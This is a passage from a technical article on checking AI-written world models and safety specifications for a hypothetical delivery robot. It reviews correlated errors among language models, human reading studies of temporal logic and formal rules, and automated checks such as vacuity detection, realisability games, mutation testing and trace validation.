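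Using sets of probabilities is a partial remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle Knightian uncertainty, which nobody can sensibly express as a single number. Engineers might give the oil model a range of weights from 0 to 5 per cent instead of exactly 1 per cent. The guarantee must then hold for every weight in that range, so the chance that a robot at 1.4 m/s cannot stop in time is at most 5 per cent. The method becomes ordinary weighting if the range shrinks to a single number, and it amounts to requiring safety in every model if each model's range runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

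A set of models can also leave part of the world unspecified, as a nondeterministic model of pedestrians does. The set then only has to include the truth, which is much easier to believe than that one theory is right in every detail.

However, a very wide set of possible weights makes it hard to learn from tests. Suppose a test stop has a result that is 20 times as likely on a clean floor as on an oily one. If the oil model's weight was at most 5 per cent before the test, its upper limit falls to about 0.26 per cent. If the weight could be anything up to 100 per cent, the upper limit stays at 100 per cent however many such tests the engineers carry out. The engineers therefore have to rule out some weights before testing, and they cannot use the proof to decide which.

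### Models written by AI systems

Until recently, the cost of writing several versions limited all these methods. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. World models may become cheap in the same way, since Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write them as programs that contain probabilities. In an afternoon, an engineer could ask ten AI systems for one model each of the same corridor, but the systems have learned from much of the same text.

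In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one language model to mark the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes that it also made.

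A guarantee that requires safety in several world models depends on how often they are all wrong together, whereas these figures show how alike two models' mistakes are once both are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often models are all wrong together. The best language model it tested answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so all of them were wrong on 1.6 per cent. If 15 models were each wrong half the time, and their errors were independent, they would all be wrong on only about 0.003 per cent of the questions.

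The legal test also shows why letting any one model veto an action is more useful than having the models vote. A lawyer who sees fourteen wrong answers and one right one cannot tell which is right. An engineer who requires an action to be safe in every model doesn't need to know which model is right, because a single model that includes the danger is enough to block the action. The drawback is a false alarm whenever one model includes a danger that does not exist.

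Forecasts are closer to what a world model has to provide. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 questions about future events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent, rather than the 67 per cent expected if their errors were uncorrelated. GPT-4o is now an old model, but since accurate models have been found to share more errors, there is little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

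None of these studies tested AI systems on writing world models. The correlation might be lower for that task, or it might be higher because the systems would probably all work from the same description of the corridor. Krentsel and colleagues similarly argue that adding more AI agents to review software cannot remove a risk if they all rely on the same incomplete documents. Giving each system different records, such as floor plans, cleaning rotas and accident reports, may therefore help more than buying models from different companies.

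Engineers can check the result by testing the models together on real situations with known outcomes and counting how often all the models exclude what happened. Showing that this rate is low takes as much evidence as it would for a single model. Assuming independence seemed to establish a rate of one in a million without such testing. By the figures that Littlewood and colleagues give, supporting that rate with 99 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 million representative cases without a joint failure.

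## Human review of specifications and models

Somebody has to read the safety specification and judge whether it expresses what people want, because recordings of real situations can't show this. Recordings can show that a world model is wrong, but somebody who knows the corridor still has to look for what the model leaves out. Software engineers have organised this kind of reading since the 1970s, and researchers have measured how many mistakes it finds.

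### Inspections and active reviews

The best-known review procedure is the Fagan inspection, which Michael Fagan developed at IBM and published in 1976. A moderator picks the reviewers and hands out the document, and its author gives them an overview. Each reviewer then studies it alone. At a meeting, one participant, the reader, paraphrases the document piece by piece while the others raise possible faults and a recorder lists them. The author later corrects the faults, and the moderator checks the corrections. Paraphrasing helps because it exposes sentences that the reader and the author understand differently.

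In 1985 David Parnas and David Weiss argued that such reviews often fail because every reviewer has the same vague task of reading everything and reporting whatever seems wrong. In their active reviews, each reviewer reads for a specific purpose and answers questions that require using the document. For the delivery robot, the organisers of a conventional review might ask whether the assumptions about braking are complete, and a tired reviewer could say yes. In an active review, they would ask which floor surface in the building has the least grip and what the robot's stopping distance on it is. A reviewer who picks the freshly mopped corridor will get 2.4 m, which is farther than the robot can detect a person.

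Two later methods use the same idea. In scenario-based reading, each reviewer follows a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as data that two parts of a document define differently. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer does part of the job of someone who will rely on the document. For example, a reviewer acting as a tester writes test cases from the requirements. If nobody can write a test for a requirement, it is probably too vague.

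### How many faults reviewers find

Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili compared these methods in an experiment with 48 graduate students, published in 1995. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected the requirements for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors a steam generator. The documents were 31 and 24 pages long and written mostly in a formal notation based on tables. The researchers knew of 26 faults in the first and 42 in the second, none of which they had planted.

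Each reviewer spent up to two hours looking for faults alone, and the team then met for up to two hours. Some teams had no set method, some used a checklist, and in the rest each member followed a different scenario. The student teams that used scenarios found 51 per cent of the known faults, compared with 35 per cent for the other student teams. For the professionals, the figures were 38 and 21 per cent. Checklists, the usual method in industry, were no better than having no method. The professionals' meetings found an average of 5.0 per cent of the faults for the first time, but the teams failed to record 6.7 per cent that a member had already found alone.

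Even with the best method, the professionals missed 62 per cent of the known faults, and there may have been others the researchers hadn't found. If such teams reviewed the same document and missed faults independently, it would take ten of them to bring the expected share of missed faults below 1 per cent. It would probably take more, since separate teams, like the programmers who wrote the 27 anti-missile programs, tend to make some of the same mistakes. However, the participants had only just learned the notation, and Porter and Votta note that reviewers in industry may know more about the system they are reviewing.

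Researchers tested perspective-based reading with developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in the mid-1990s. The developers read some general documents and some from NASA's own field, using either perspective-based reading or their usual method. Wherever the results differed significantly, perspective-based reading did better, but it helped less with the NASA documents. The developers may have fallen back on old habits when the material was familiar. In a later experiment with 18 practitioners reading software designs, three-person teams using perspective-based reading were 41 per cent more effective than teams using checklists.

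These results leave open whether reviewers reading from different perspectives find different faults. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested this in *Are the perspectives really different?* with 30 graduate students, ten for each of three perspectives. They found no significant difference in which faults the groups detected, and concluded that combining perspectives may cover no more faults than using one. If they are right, the benefit may come from giving each reviewer a task to do with the document, whether or not the tasks differ.

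### Tables at Darlington

The best-known industrial review of this kind took place at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, where software controlled two emergency shutdown systems. In the late 1980s the Canadian regulator was not satisfied that the software was safe, and Parnas advised it on how to find out. The review divided the work among four teams:

1. The first team rewrote the requirements as tables.
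2. The second team studied the program and wrote tables describing what each part of it did, without using the first team's tables.
3. The third team compared the two sets of tables and either showed that they agreed or listed the differences.
4. The fourth team audited the others' work.

A table makes omissions visible because its rows have to cover every case. A table for the delivery robot might look like this:

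| Sensor reading | Robot is moving | Robot is standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Person within 1.5 m | Brake | Stay |
| No person within 1.5 m | Continue | Start if there is a delivery |
| No valid reading | ? | ? |

An author writing in ordinary prose could easily forget the case in the last row. In a table, the three readings must together cover everything the sensor can report, and software can check that they do. But if the sensor misses a person in dark clothing, that case falls in the second row, and the table still looks complete.

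The Darlington review took much longer than planned. The regulator eventually allowed the station to operate but required the owner to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain and review. The review's detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many faults there were. A verifier could now do much of the second and third teams' work, but not the first team's, which was to establish what the shutdown systems were supposed to do.

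### Reading temporal logic

Engineers often write safety specifications for robots in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic also allows measured quantities and time limits. A rule for the delivery robot might be:

> always (if the sensor detects a person, then within 2 seconds the speed is 0)

Without the word "always", the formula would apply only to the moment the robot starts. A robot that started in an empty corridor would satisfy it even if it hit someone a minute later.

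This is a common mistake. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such errors after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist explained temporal logic incorrectly and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice. They tested students in university logic courses and 29 researchers who had used temporal logic before. The table shows the share of wrong answers for the researchers and for the largest group of students to take the final set of questions.

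| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% | 15% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". About half of the students misunderstood "until" when reading them. In this logic, "the robot waits until someone loads it" also means that someone will load it, which the everyday sentence does not imply.

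People did much better when they had to judge whether a formula allowed one particular sequence of events. In 116 answers to such questions, the researchers made only four of the mistakes that Greenman and colleagues had catalogued.

A reviewer has the harder task of judging every sequence that a specification allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on this task in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, using a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting the red players, who stood still. Each participant saw 30 specifications and had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

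The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 per cent on average. Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who reviewed safety specifications this way would tend to approve even those that permit an accident.

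The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. The format, whether a formula, an indented English version or a decision tree, made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and found that none included a test of this with people.

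Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help people judge specifications better by making them work through examples. Participants judged ten specifications for a simpler game, with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three winning paths that a specification allowed before calling it valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. In one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

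Participants who drew paths were 66 per cent accurate without the software check and 67 per cent accurate with it, compared with 62 per cent for those who drew nothing. The differences were not statistically significant, and drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. When a specification was invalid, those who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They evidently understood the formula well enough to follow it, but had not looked for a path that satisfied it and still lost. One participant did, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and checking whether the rules would stop it.

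Researchers found similar problems with Z, a specification language based on set theory. According to Siu and colleagues, Rick Vinter and colleagues showed in the 1990s that computer scientists trained in Z often used everyday reasoning instead of logic, especially when a specification mentioned real objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. Students on a specification course did better in a 2014 study led by Andreas Bollin. They interpreted symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time and logical implications 79 per cent, but incomplete operations only 63 per cent.

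### What the reading experiments leave out

Most participants in the two game experiments were members of the public, and those in the second spent about two to four minutes on each specification. They had no colleagues to consult and no verification software beyond the check on drawn paths. A team reviewing a nuclear shutdown system has months, knows the plant and can run any tool it chooses. We therefore cannot use the results to estimate how often such a team would approve a bad specification, but they do undermine the assumption that a short, precise specification is easy to check.

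The games also had an exact winning condition, which the researchers needed to mark the answers. A verifier could therefore have solved every problem without human help. Participants were doing deduction, which computers do better. In a real review, people have to compare a specification with wishes that nobody has fully written down. Hurley and colleagues expect this to be harder, since people struggled even when the aim was simple and explicit. It could be easier in one respect, because an experienced engineer may recognise a dangerous behaviour immediately once someone points it out.

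There is some evidence that experts miss errors even without a laboratory time limit. Cryspen's experts did not notice the wrong rounding constant in their specification of ML-KEM. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes another flawed specification, which expert reviewers had rated as "strong", for a program meant to find the elements that two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats, but it did not require the result to include all the shared elements. A program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated test exposed the mistake.

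### Judging examples instead of formulas

The experts would probably have noticed the problem if someone had asked whether an empty list was an acceptable answer for [1, 2] and [2, 3]. This suggests dividing the work so that software finds what a specification allows and people say whether they want it.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does this for programs written by language models. For example, a developer's request for a program that removes duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program might therefore return [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidate programs give different results, shows the developer a possible result and asks whether it is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer. In a study with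 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder.

That study was small and concerned short programs. Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested a similar method on formal rules with larger groups. Their tool, PICK, works as follows:

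1. The user describes in English what the rule should do.
2. A language model proposes several formal versions, typically about four.
3. The software calculates examples on which the versions disagree and shows two at a time.
4. The user accepts or rejects each example, or marks it as unsure.
5. The software drops a version after two answers count against it, and continues until one well-supported version remains or none does.

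For each task in the table below, 50 people chose from a list of formal versions, and another 50 judged examples without seeing the list. The first four tasks involved regular expressions, patterns that describe what text a program should accept. The others involved rules about who may use which files or machines.

| Task | Correct when choosing from the list | Correct when judging examples |
|---|---|---|
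| Strings of the letters a and b | 22% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 84% |
| Calendar dates | 26% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% |
| Access to company accounts | 40% | 70% |
| Access to students' grades | 46% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 64% |

The difference was statistically significant for four of the seven tasks. The result for calendar dates is particularly relevant to safety because none of the versions offered was correct. Most people who read the list still picked one, while most of those who judged examples rejected them all. None of the thirteen people in the list group who regularly used regular expressions got both the dates and the strings of letters right.

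Prasad and colleagues also tried the tool on temporal logic. People recruited online, who were not assumed to know the logic, arrived at the right formula 56 per cent of the time. In two earlier studies, trained people wrote the right formula for the same sentences 43 and 44 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the tool, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the tool's candidates always included the right one. Even with the right formula among the candidates, the tool's users failed to arrive at it in 44 per cent of cases.

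*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that can search through millions of formulas in this way. Users only label sequences of events as acceptable or not and, when they can, answer questions in ordinary language. Each label removes every formula that conflicts with it. This is efficient, but a mistaken label would remove the right formula. In early trials of PICK, one adverse answer was enough to eliminate a candidate, and many people accidentally eliminated all of them, so the tool now normally requires two.

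Examples that separate the candidates may also fail to reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. Suppose a language model proposes five rules for the delivery robot that differ in how quickly it must stop after detecting a person. The examples will help the robot's owner choose a stopping time. But if each example records only the sensor's output and the robot's speed, none will show the person in dark clothing, whom the sensor misses. The owner might notice the omission in a film of the corridor, but only if somebody thought to film such a person.

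Software can also look for borderline behaviour within a single specification. Signal temporal logic can give each behaviour a number for the margin by which it satisfies a formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers a varied set of behaviours that only just pass, though they did not test this in their experiment. For example, reviewers might see the robot stop one centimetre from someone's foot, and its owner might then decide that "never touches" is too weak. They also suggest recruiting lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants, who are used to looking for ways to obey a rule while defeating its purpose.

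There is less evidence for diagrams. The decision trees in the capture-the-flag experiment did not improve accuracy, and participants tended to prefer the English text. Tables helped organise the work at Darlington, but nobody ran the same review without them for comparison.

### Auditing at the scale of AI

Reviewers will have far more to read if AI systems write the models and proofs. The professionals at Lucent had two hours to review about 30 pages. At that pace, one person would need four or five months of full-time work to read a 10,000-page model once, and could still miss most of its faults.

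The Safeguarded AI programme is funding tools to deal with this. Ammann writes that as software gets better at finding proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people need to audit carefully. The programme wants auditing tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Other tools would help people state goals they have never put into words, move between text and diagrams, and trace who or what made each choice in a model. The programme aims to let a small team of people check the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

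The PICK results give some support to this approach, at least for short rules. But the plan describes capabilities the programme hopes to develop and contains no measurements of how well reviewers perform with them. If reviewers stopped reading all the assumptions and read only those a tool selected, the tool would also become part of the trusted base.

Ammann treats the choice of reviewers as a separate problem. A specification may set an acceptable level of risk or favour one group's interests over another's, so the programme is also looking for ways to let the people affected deliberate about it. Even if both understood the formula correctly, the owner of the delivery robot might accept a rule that lets it brush past people at walking pace, while a hospital patient on crutches might not.

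### Asking experts about the world

Reviewing a world model requires different knowledge from reviewing a specification. Patients can say what they want from a robot, but they may know nothing about its brakes. A brake engineer who understands the equations and a cleaner who knows when the floor is wet may each spot a false assumption that the other would accept.

A safety specification is dangerous if it allows something that people would reject, whereas a world model that is supposed to be an over-approximation is dangerous if it excludes something that can really happen. Showing an expert typical runs of the model would therefore reveal less than showing runs that the model rules out and asking whether anything similar has ever occurred. If, in the model, the robot always stops within 1.4 m, the engineers could ask the cleaner whether the robot has ever slid for 2 m, which the cleaner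 could answer without reading any logic.

Chemical engineers raise such questions systematically with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team combines each quantity in a plant's design with guide words such as "no", "less" and "late". For the delivery robot, "less deceleration" would lead the team to consider the wet floor, and "no detection" would lead them to consider the person in dark clothing. The method is less likely to expose a danger involving something the design does not mention, such as a stack of parcels that slides off when the robot brakes.

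None of the experiments described above measured how well experts review world models. Porter and Votta included missing information about the environment in their list of possible faults, but their three scenarios dealt with inconsistent data and with functions that were wrong, missing or ambiguous. The detection rate of 38 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers would notice a missing fact about a floor. Participants in the specification experiments were given the rules of the game, so they never had to ask whether those rules described the world correctly.

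Accidents provide only indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch omissions. Experienced engineers accepted the assumption that an A320 on the runway would compress both its shock absorbers, but there is no record of how many equally plausible but faulty assumptions their colleagues caught in time. A direct test would give experts the original versions of world models whose omissions were later discovered in service, and count how many omissions they found without having heard about the failures. It would also have to count false alarms, because reviewers who objected to every assumption would find all the real omissions but leave engineers without a usable model.

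## Automated checks that expose faulty specifications

Software can find some faults in a specification without information about what people want. It can test whether the specification holds for a trivial reason, requires something impossible, or accepts a program that somebody has deliberately broken.

### Vacuous passes

Suppose the delivery robot has this rule:

> always (if the sensor detects a person, then the robot eventually stops)

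A **vacuous pass** occurs when a specification holds for a trivial reason. Suppose a rule says that if a robot detects a person, it must brake, but the engineer who builds the world model forgets to connect the sensor. The robot then never detects anyone in the model. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the verifier reports that the rule holds, and it would do so even if the robot had no brakes.

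Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an automatic test for such cases in 1997. It starts from a model and a formula that has already passed:

1. The software replaces the part of the formula that states what must happen, here "the robot stops", with "false".
2. The verifier checks the altered formula, which now means that the sensor never detects a person.
3. If the altered formula also passes, the original pass was vacuous.
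4. If it fails, the verifier returns a run in which the sensor does detect someone. The original formula holds, so the robot stops in that run, and engineers can study it as an example of the rule at work.

One replacement is enough because "false" is the strictest possible condition, so a rule that passes with "false" in that place would pass with anything there. Beer and colleagues reported that about 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. The figure comes from one company's experience, not a controlled study.

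Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the test in 1999 to more kinds of formula and to every part of a formula. Suppose the sensor is now connected, and the robot stops at the end of each delivery whether or not anyone is near. Beer's test raises no alarm, because people do appear in the model. The extended test does raise one, because the rule still passes when the software replaces "the sensor detects a person" with "true", so detection makes no difference to the result. The engineer should have written "within 2 seconds" instead of "eventually", because the rule as written allows a robot to hit someone, finish its delivery and then stop.

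*LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security properties for chips, restates the theory behind these tests. Checking a whole formula for vacuity takes at most about one ordinary verification run for each of its parts. The problem becomes much harder when the same part occurs several times, because no single replacement is then the most demanding. For formulas that don't involve time, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) defines a part as irrelevant if replacing it with "true" and with "false" leaves the result unchanged. That test can mislead for formulas that do involve time. For example, the formula "either the door is open in every possible next state, or it is closed in every possible next state" passes whether we replace "open" with "true" or with "false". But it fails if the door could be either open or closed in the next state, so whether the door is open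 does matter.

Engineers also have to work out which vacuity warnings matter. A rule about what to do when the main brake fails will pass vacuously if they deliberately left brake failures out of the model. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that would still pass if strengthened. It objects that Kupferman and Vardi did not address whether their closer examination was practical or useful. *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, by Ben-David and Kupferman, acknowledges that users find many of the results highly informative and others meaningless, and proposes ranking them.

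The tests also take time, since each replacement requires another run. *Exploiting Resolution Proofs to Speed Up LTL Vacuity Detection for BMC* (Simmonds, Davies and colleagues, 2007) avoids some of these runs by examining the verifier's proof for the original formula. If the proof never uses a part of the formula, that part cannot have affected the result.

Replacing parts of the rule "the robot never touches a *detected* person" does not expose its fault. In a model where the sensor sometimes detects people and sometimes misses them, every part of the rule affects whether it holds. The rule passes for a good reason, but it does not protect a person in dark clothing whom the sensor misses.

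### Contradictions and impossible demands

A contradiction in the world model produces the most extreme vacuous pass. If one file sets the robot's reaction time to at most 0.2 s and another sets it to at least 0.3 s, no run can satisfy both. The verifier will then prove any rule, including both "the robot never touches anyone" and "the robot always touches someone". To catch this, engineers use a solver to look for one run that satisfies every assumption. The Airlock in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a small version of this check for every tool call.

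If a solver finds a run that satisfies all the assumptions, this shows only that the assumptions are compatible. They may still exclude most of what happens in the corridor. Engineers can look for these gaps by using the solver to search for particular runs, such as one in which two people approach at once. If the solver shows that no such run exists, they can investigate why.

Requirements can also undermine each other before anyone has built a system to check them against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* deals with specifications at this stage. For example, an engineer might write two rules for the delivery robot:

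> **A:** If the sensor fails while the robot is moving, the robot brakes.
>
> **B:** The robot is never moving while the sensor has failed.

In any system that satisfies requirement B, the situation described in requirement A never arises, so A adds nothing. An engineer who wrote both probably meant something different by at least one of them.

The problem with rule B is worse, because no controller can guarantee it. The sensor may fail while the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, and the robot cannot stop instantly. The specification is therefore *unrealisable*. The two rules are still consistent, because both hold in a run where the sensor never fails.

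Software tests for this by treating the specification as a game between the environment, which determines when sensors fail and where people walk, and the controller, which determines how the robot moves. The specification is realisable if the controller has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. If there is no such strategy, the software can return a winning strategy for the environment as an explanation, in this case "wait until the robot is moving, then make the sensor fail". Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that the computation can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the length of a temporal formula, so engineers often use only simpler formulas.

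Making a specification realisable usually means assuming more about the world. A delivery robot cannot be guaranteed both to deliver every parcel and to stay away from people, because somebody might stand in the corridor for ever. The engineers could require delivery only if people eventually move aside, but then they would have to defend that assumption. The controller could also avoid the delivery requirement by trapping someone against a wall, which would make the assumption false.

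A specification can pass all these checks and still be nearly worthless. For example, "The robot is switched on or off" is consistent, but every controller satisfies it.

### Coverage and mutation

Coverage tools measure how much of a program a test or proof exercises. The simplest ones list the lines that no run reached. A line that does run may still have no influence on whether the proof succeeds, so mutation tests for that influence. An engineer makes small deliberate errors in a program, one at a time, and repeats the proof on each faulty version, or *mutant*. If the proof still succeeds, either the change was harmless or the specification permits the error.

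Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand when they disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests and found that the program still passed. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (Bugrara, 2019) used mutation on SimpleMultiSig, an Ethereum wallet program that releases money only when several owners have signed. The version Bugrara verified requires three signatures, and its specification has seven rules. One rule is that a payment must fail if any of the three signers is not an owner. The prover established all seven rules for the correct program, in 2 to 49 minutes each.

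Bugrara then wrote 32 mutants and checked that the prover failed to prove the specification for each one. A mutant counted as caught if at least one rule could not be proved. The table gives the results for three of the mutants.

| Error introduced | Rules proved | Rules that failed | Rules that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wallet calls the recipient twice | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| The message that the owners sign contains a 0 in place of a fixed code | 1 | 0 | 6 |
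| The wallet no longer checks that the three signatures come from different owners | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The evidence for the second mutant is weaker than for the others. The prover ran for three hours without finishing or refuting any rule. Bugrara assumed it would never finish, because every rule had taken less than an hour on the correct program. That is plausible, but a prover may also be slow for reasons unrelated to the error.

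Mutation testing checks the prover as well as the specification. Bugrara's prover returned only yes or no, and a faulty prover might have returned yes for everything, as the tool that ran IronFleet's verifier did. A single mutant would have exposed such a fault.

The 32 mutants show little about other kinds of error. All seven rules concern the function that makes payments, and none covers the code that records the wallet's owners when it is created. A mutant that recorded the wrong owners would presumably have passed. Bugrara lists this code among the omissions, along with changes in the wallet's balance and *re-entrancy*, in which the recipient's program calls the wallet again before the first payment has finished. In 2016 a thief used re-entrancy to steal from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum.

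### Errors in Amazon's proofs

The best evidence on how these checks perform in industry comes from aws-c-common, a C library that underlies much of Amazon's security software. Amazon's engineers had written 169 small proofs covering about 20,000 lines of code, and the proofs reran automatically whenever the code changed. Each proof is a short C program that sets up arbitrary inputs, states what the library may assume about them, calls one function and asserts what should be true afterwards.

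For *Verifying Verified Code*, Priya, Zhou and colleagues (2021) spent a year adapting all 169 of these proofs for a second verifier, SeaHorn, and most of them for a third tool and for random testing. They found six errors in the proofs' assumptions and assertions.

| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The definition of a valid buffer checks the length in use instead of the full capacity | A vacuity check, then letting requests for memory fail |
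| A helper function treats an empty string and an empty buffer as different | Letting requests for memory fail |
| An assertion about multiplication tests whether *addition* overflows | Removing a restriction on the inputs |
| A condition says "and" where it should say "or", so the assertions behind it never run | A vacuity check |
| A proof assumes the rules for the wrong type of string | A compiler warning |
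| A stand-in for the function that deletes an entry does not reduce the number of entries | Putting the real function back |

The "and" error shows why coverage had not been enough. In simplified form, the assertion applied only if

> a < b − 5 **and** a ≥ b + 5

which no number satisfies. The coverage report from Amazon's own verifier did show that the assertions never ran, but apparently nobody acted on it for at least two years. Priya and colleagues explain that a proof may leave lines unexecuted for legitimate reasons, so a coverage report has no obvious standard for passing or failing. Their vacuity check does have one, because it requires every assertion to be reachable. It isn't free of noise either. Compilers delete code that can never run, including unreachable assertions, before the check can examine them. Warning about every deletion produced too many irrelevant warnings to be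 usable.

The researchers found the buffer error less directly. They had first assumed that a program always gets the memory it requests, which made some assertions unreachable. When they allowed requests to fail, one proof failed too, and its counterexample led them to the definition, which permitted a buffer to have nonzero capacity but no memory. Their report prompted Amazon to review all its proofs of this type, which uncovered many related problems.

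The multiplication error had gone undetected because the proof, to save computing time, allowed one of the two numbers to be only 0 or the largest 64-bit value. For those two values, addition overflows whenever multiplication does, so the wrong assertion was true. Amazon's repair arguably introduced another fault. During verification, Amazon's tool replaces the library's multiplication with its own operation, and the new assertion also uses that operation. The proof therefore compares the tool's operation with itself and does not check any code that customers run.

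Vacuity checks contributed to two of the six discoveries. Most of the others came from running the same proof under a different assumption or with more of the real code, which suggests that a second verifier is useful even when nobody doubts the first. Priya and colleagues reported that this work found no new bugs in the library itself, although their appendix lists one library function that breaks a rule of the C language. They did not know whether that function caused problems in practice. They also did not know what errors remained in the specifications.

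### Showing what a specification allows

Animation tools such as ProB, developed by Michael Leuschel and colleagues, let a user step through a specification and see which events may happen next. Suppose the rules for the delivery robot do not say what to do when the sensor returns no valid reading. In that state, ProB would list both "continue" and "brake", and the user would see that the rules allow the robot to keep driving without a valid reading.

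Alloy, from Daniel Jackson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, searches for small examples that satisfy a set of statements. An engineer could ask for a situation in which all the rules hold and the robot touches somebody. Alloy would return one with a person the sensor has missed. This works only if the specification can describe such a person.

Reimann and colleagues used a tool of this type, STL Debugger, to translate part of the driving standard ISO 34502 into signal temporal logic. The standard describes 24 kinds of dangerous traffic situation on motorways, such as another car cutting in. The tool can evaluate a formula on a given recording or generate a recording that satisfies it. When the team requested an example of their first definition of "danger", the tool produced a recording of two vehicles too far apart to affect each other. The definition was too loose,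 so they replaced it with one based on a safe following distance. They could see what a revision had changed by generating a recording that satisfied the old formula but not the new one.

The team also encountered a temporal form of vacuous pass. Many of their formulas say that a car does something *until* danger arises. In this logic, "A until B" is immediately true if B is already true. Two cars that were too close at the start of a recording therefore matched most of the scenarios before anything had happened. The team then required each scenario to begin with a short period of safety.

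They then ran seven of the formulas on recordings from German motorways, using 32,398 cases of danger between two cars. Formulas that followed the standard's wording matched 74 per cent of the cases. Formulas with a broader reading, such as one that counts a car as slowing down if it either brakes or is the slower of the two, matched 96 per cent. Such a test can show that a set of scenarios is too narrow. But the researchers selected the cases with their own formula for danger, so the cases could not include any type of danger that this formula missed.

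A generated example exposes a fault in the specification only if someone objects to it. Users may stop checking after they see a few sensible examples, as people seem to have done in the capture-the-flag experiment.

### Comparing a model with recorded runs

Engineers can also use *trace validation*, which checks a formal model of software against recordings of the real program. Conformance testing applies the same idea to physical models.

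In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) did this for a Microsoft platform that runs a tamper-proof ledger. Several computers, called nodes, hold copies of a log. A leader node sends new entries to the others, and an entry becomes final only after a majority of nodes have stored it. The team described this protocol in TLA⁺, a language for modelling systems as sequences of steps. Separate safety properties require, for example, that two nodes never apply different entries at the same position in the log.

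The comparison works as follows:

1. The engineers add statements to the program that record each message and each change in a node's role. They needed 15 of these.
2. A test program runs several nodes while delaying and dropping messages, and one shared clock puts all the recorded events in order.
3. A model checker searches for a run of the model that matches the recording line by line.
4. If there is none, the engineers examine the point where the longest partial match ends.

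The recording leaves out some events, such as lost messages, so the model checker may assume that messages disappeared between any two recorded events. The program also sometimes did in one step what the model did in two, so the team had to let the checker combine the model's two steps. On one recording, finding every matching run took about an hour, while a search that stopped at the first match took less than a second.

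A mismatch between the program and the model does not show which of them is wrong. In one case, when a node rejected a message from the leader, the leader's record of how much of the log that node had stored could go down in the program but stayed the same in the model. The team changed one line of the model to match the program and looked for violations of the safety properties. They found one after a sequence of 34 states, and a test on the real program confirmed that the leader could treat entries as final too early.

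Conventional tests had already triggered another of the bugs, which let a node delete entries that were supposed to be permanent. The tests still passed because their conditions were too weak and were checked only at selected moments. The same test runs failed trace validation, which compared every recorded step with the model.

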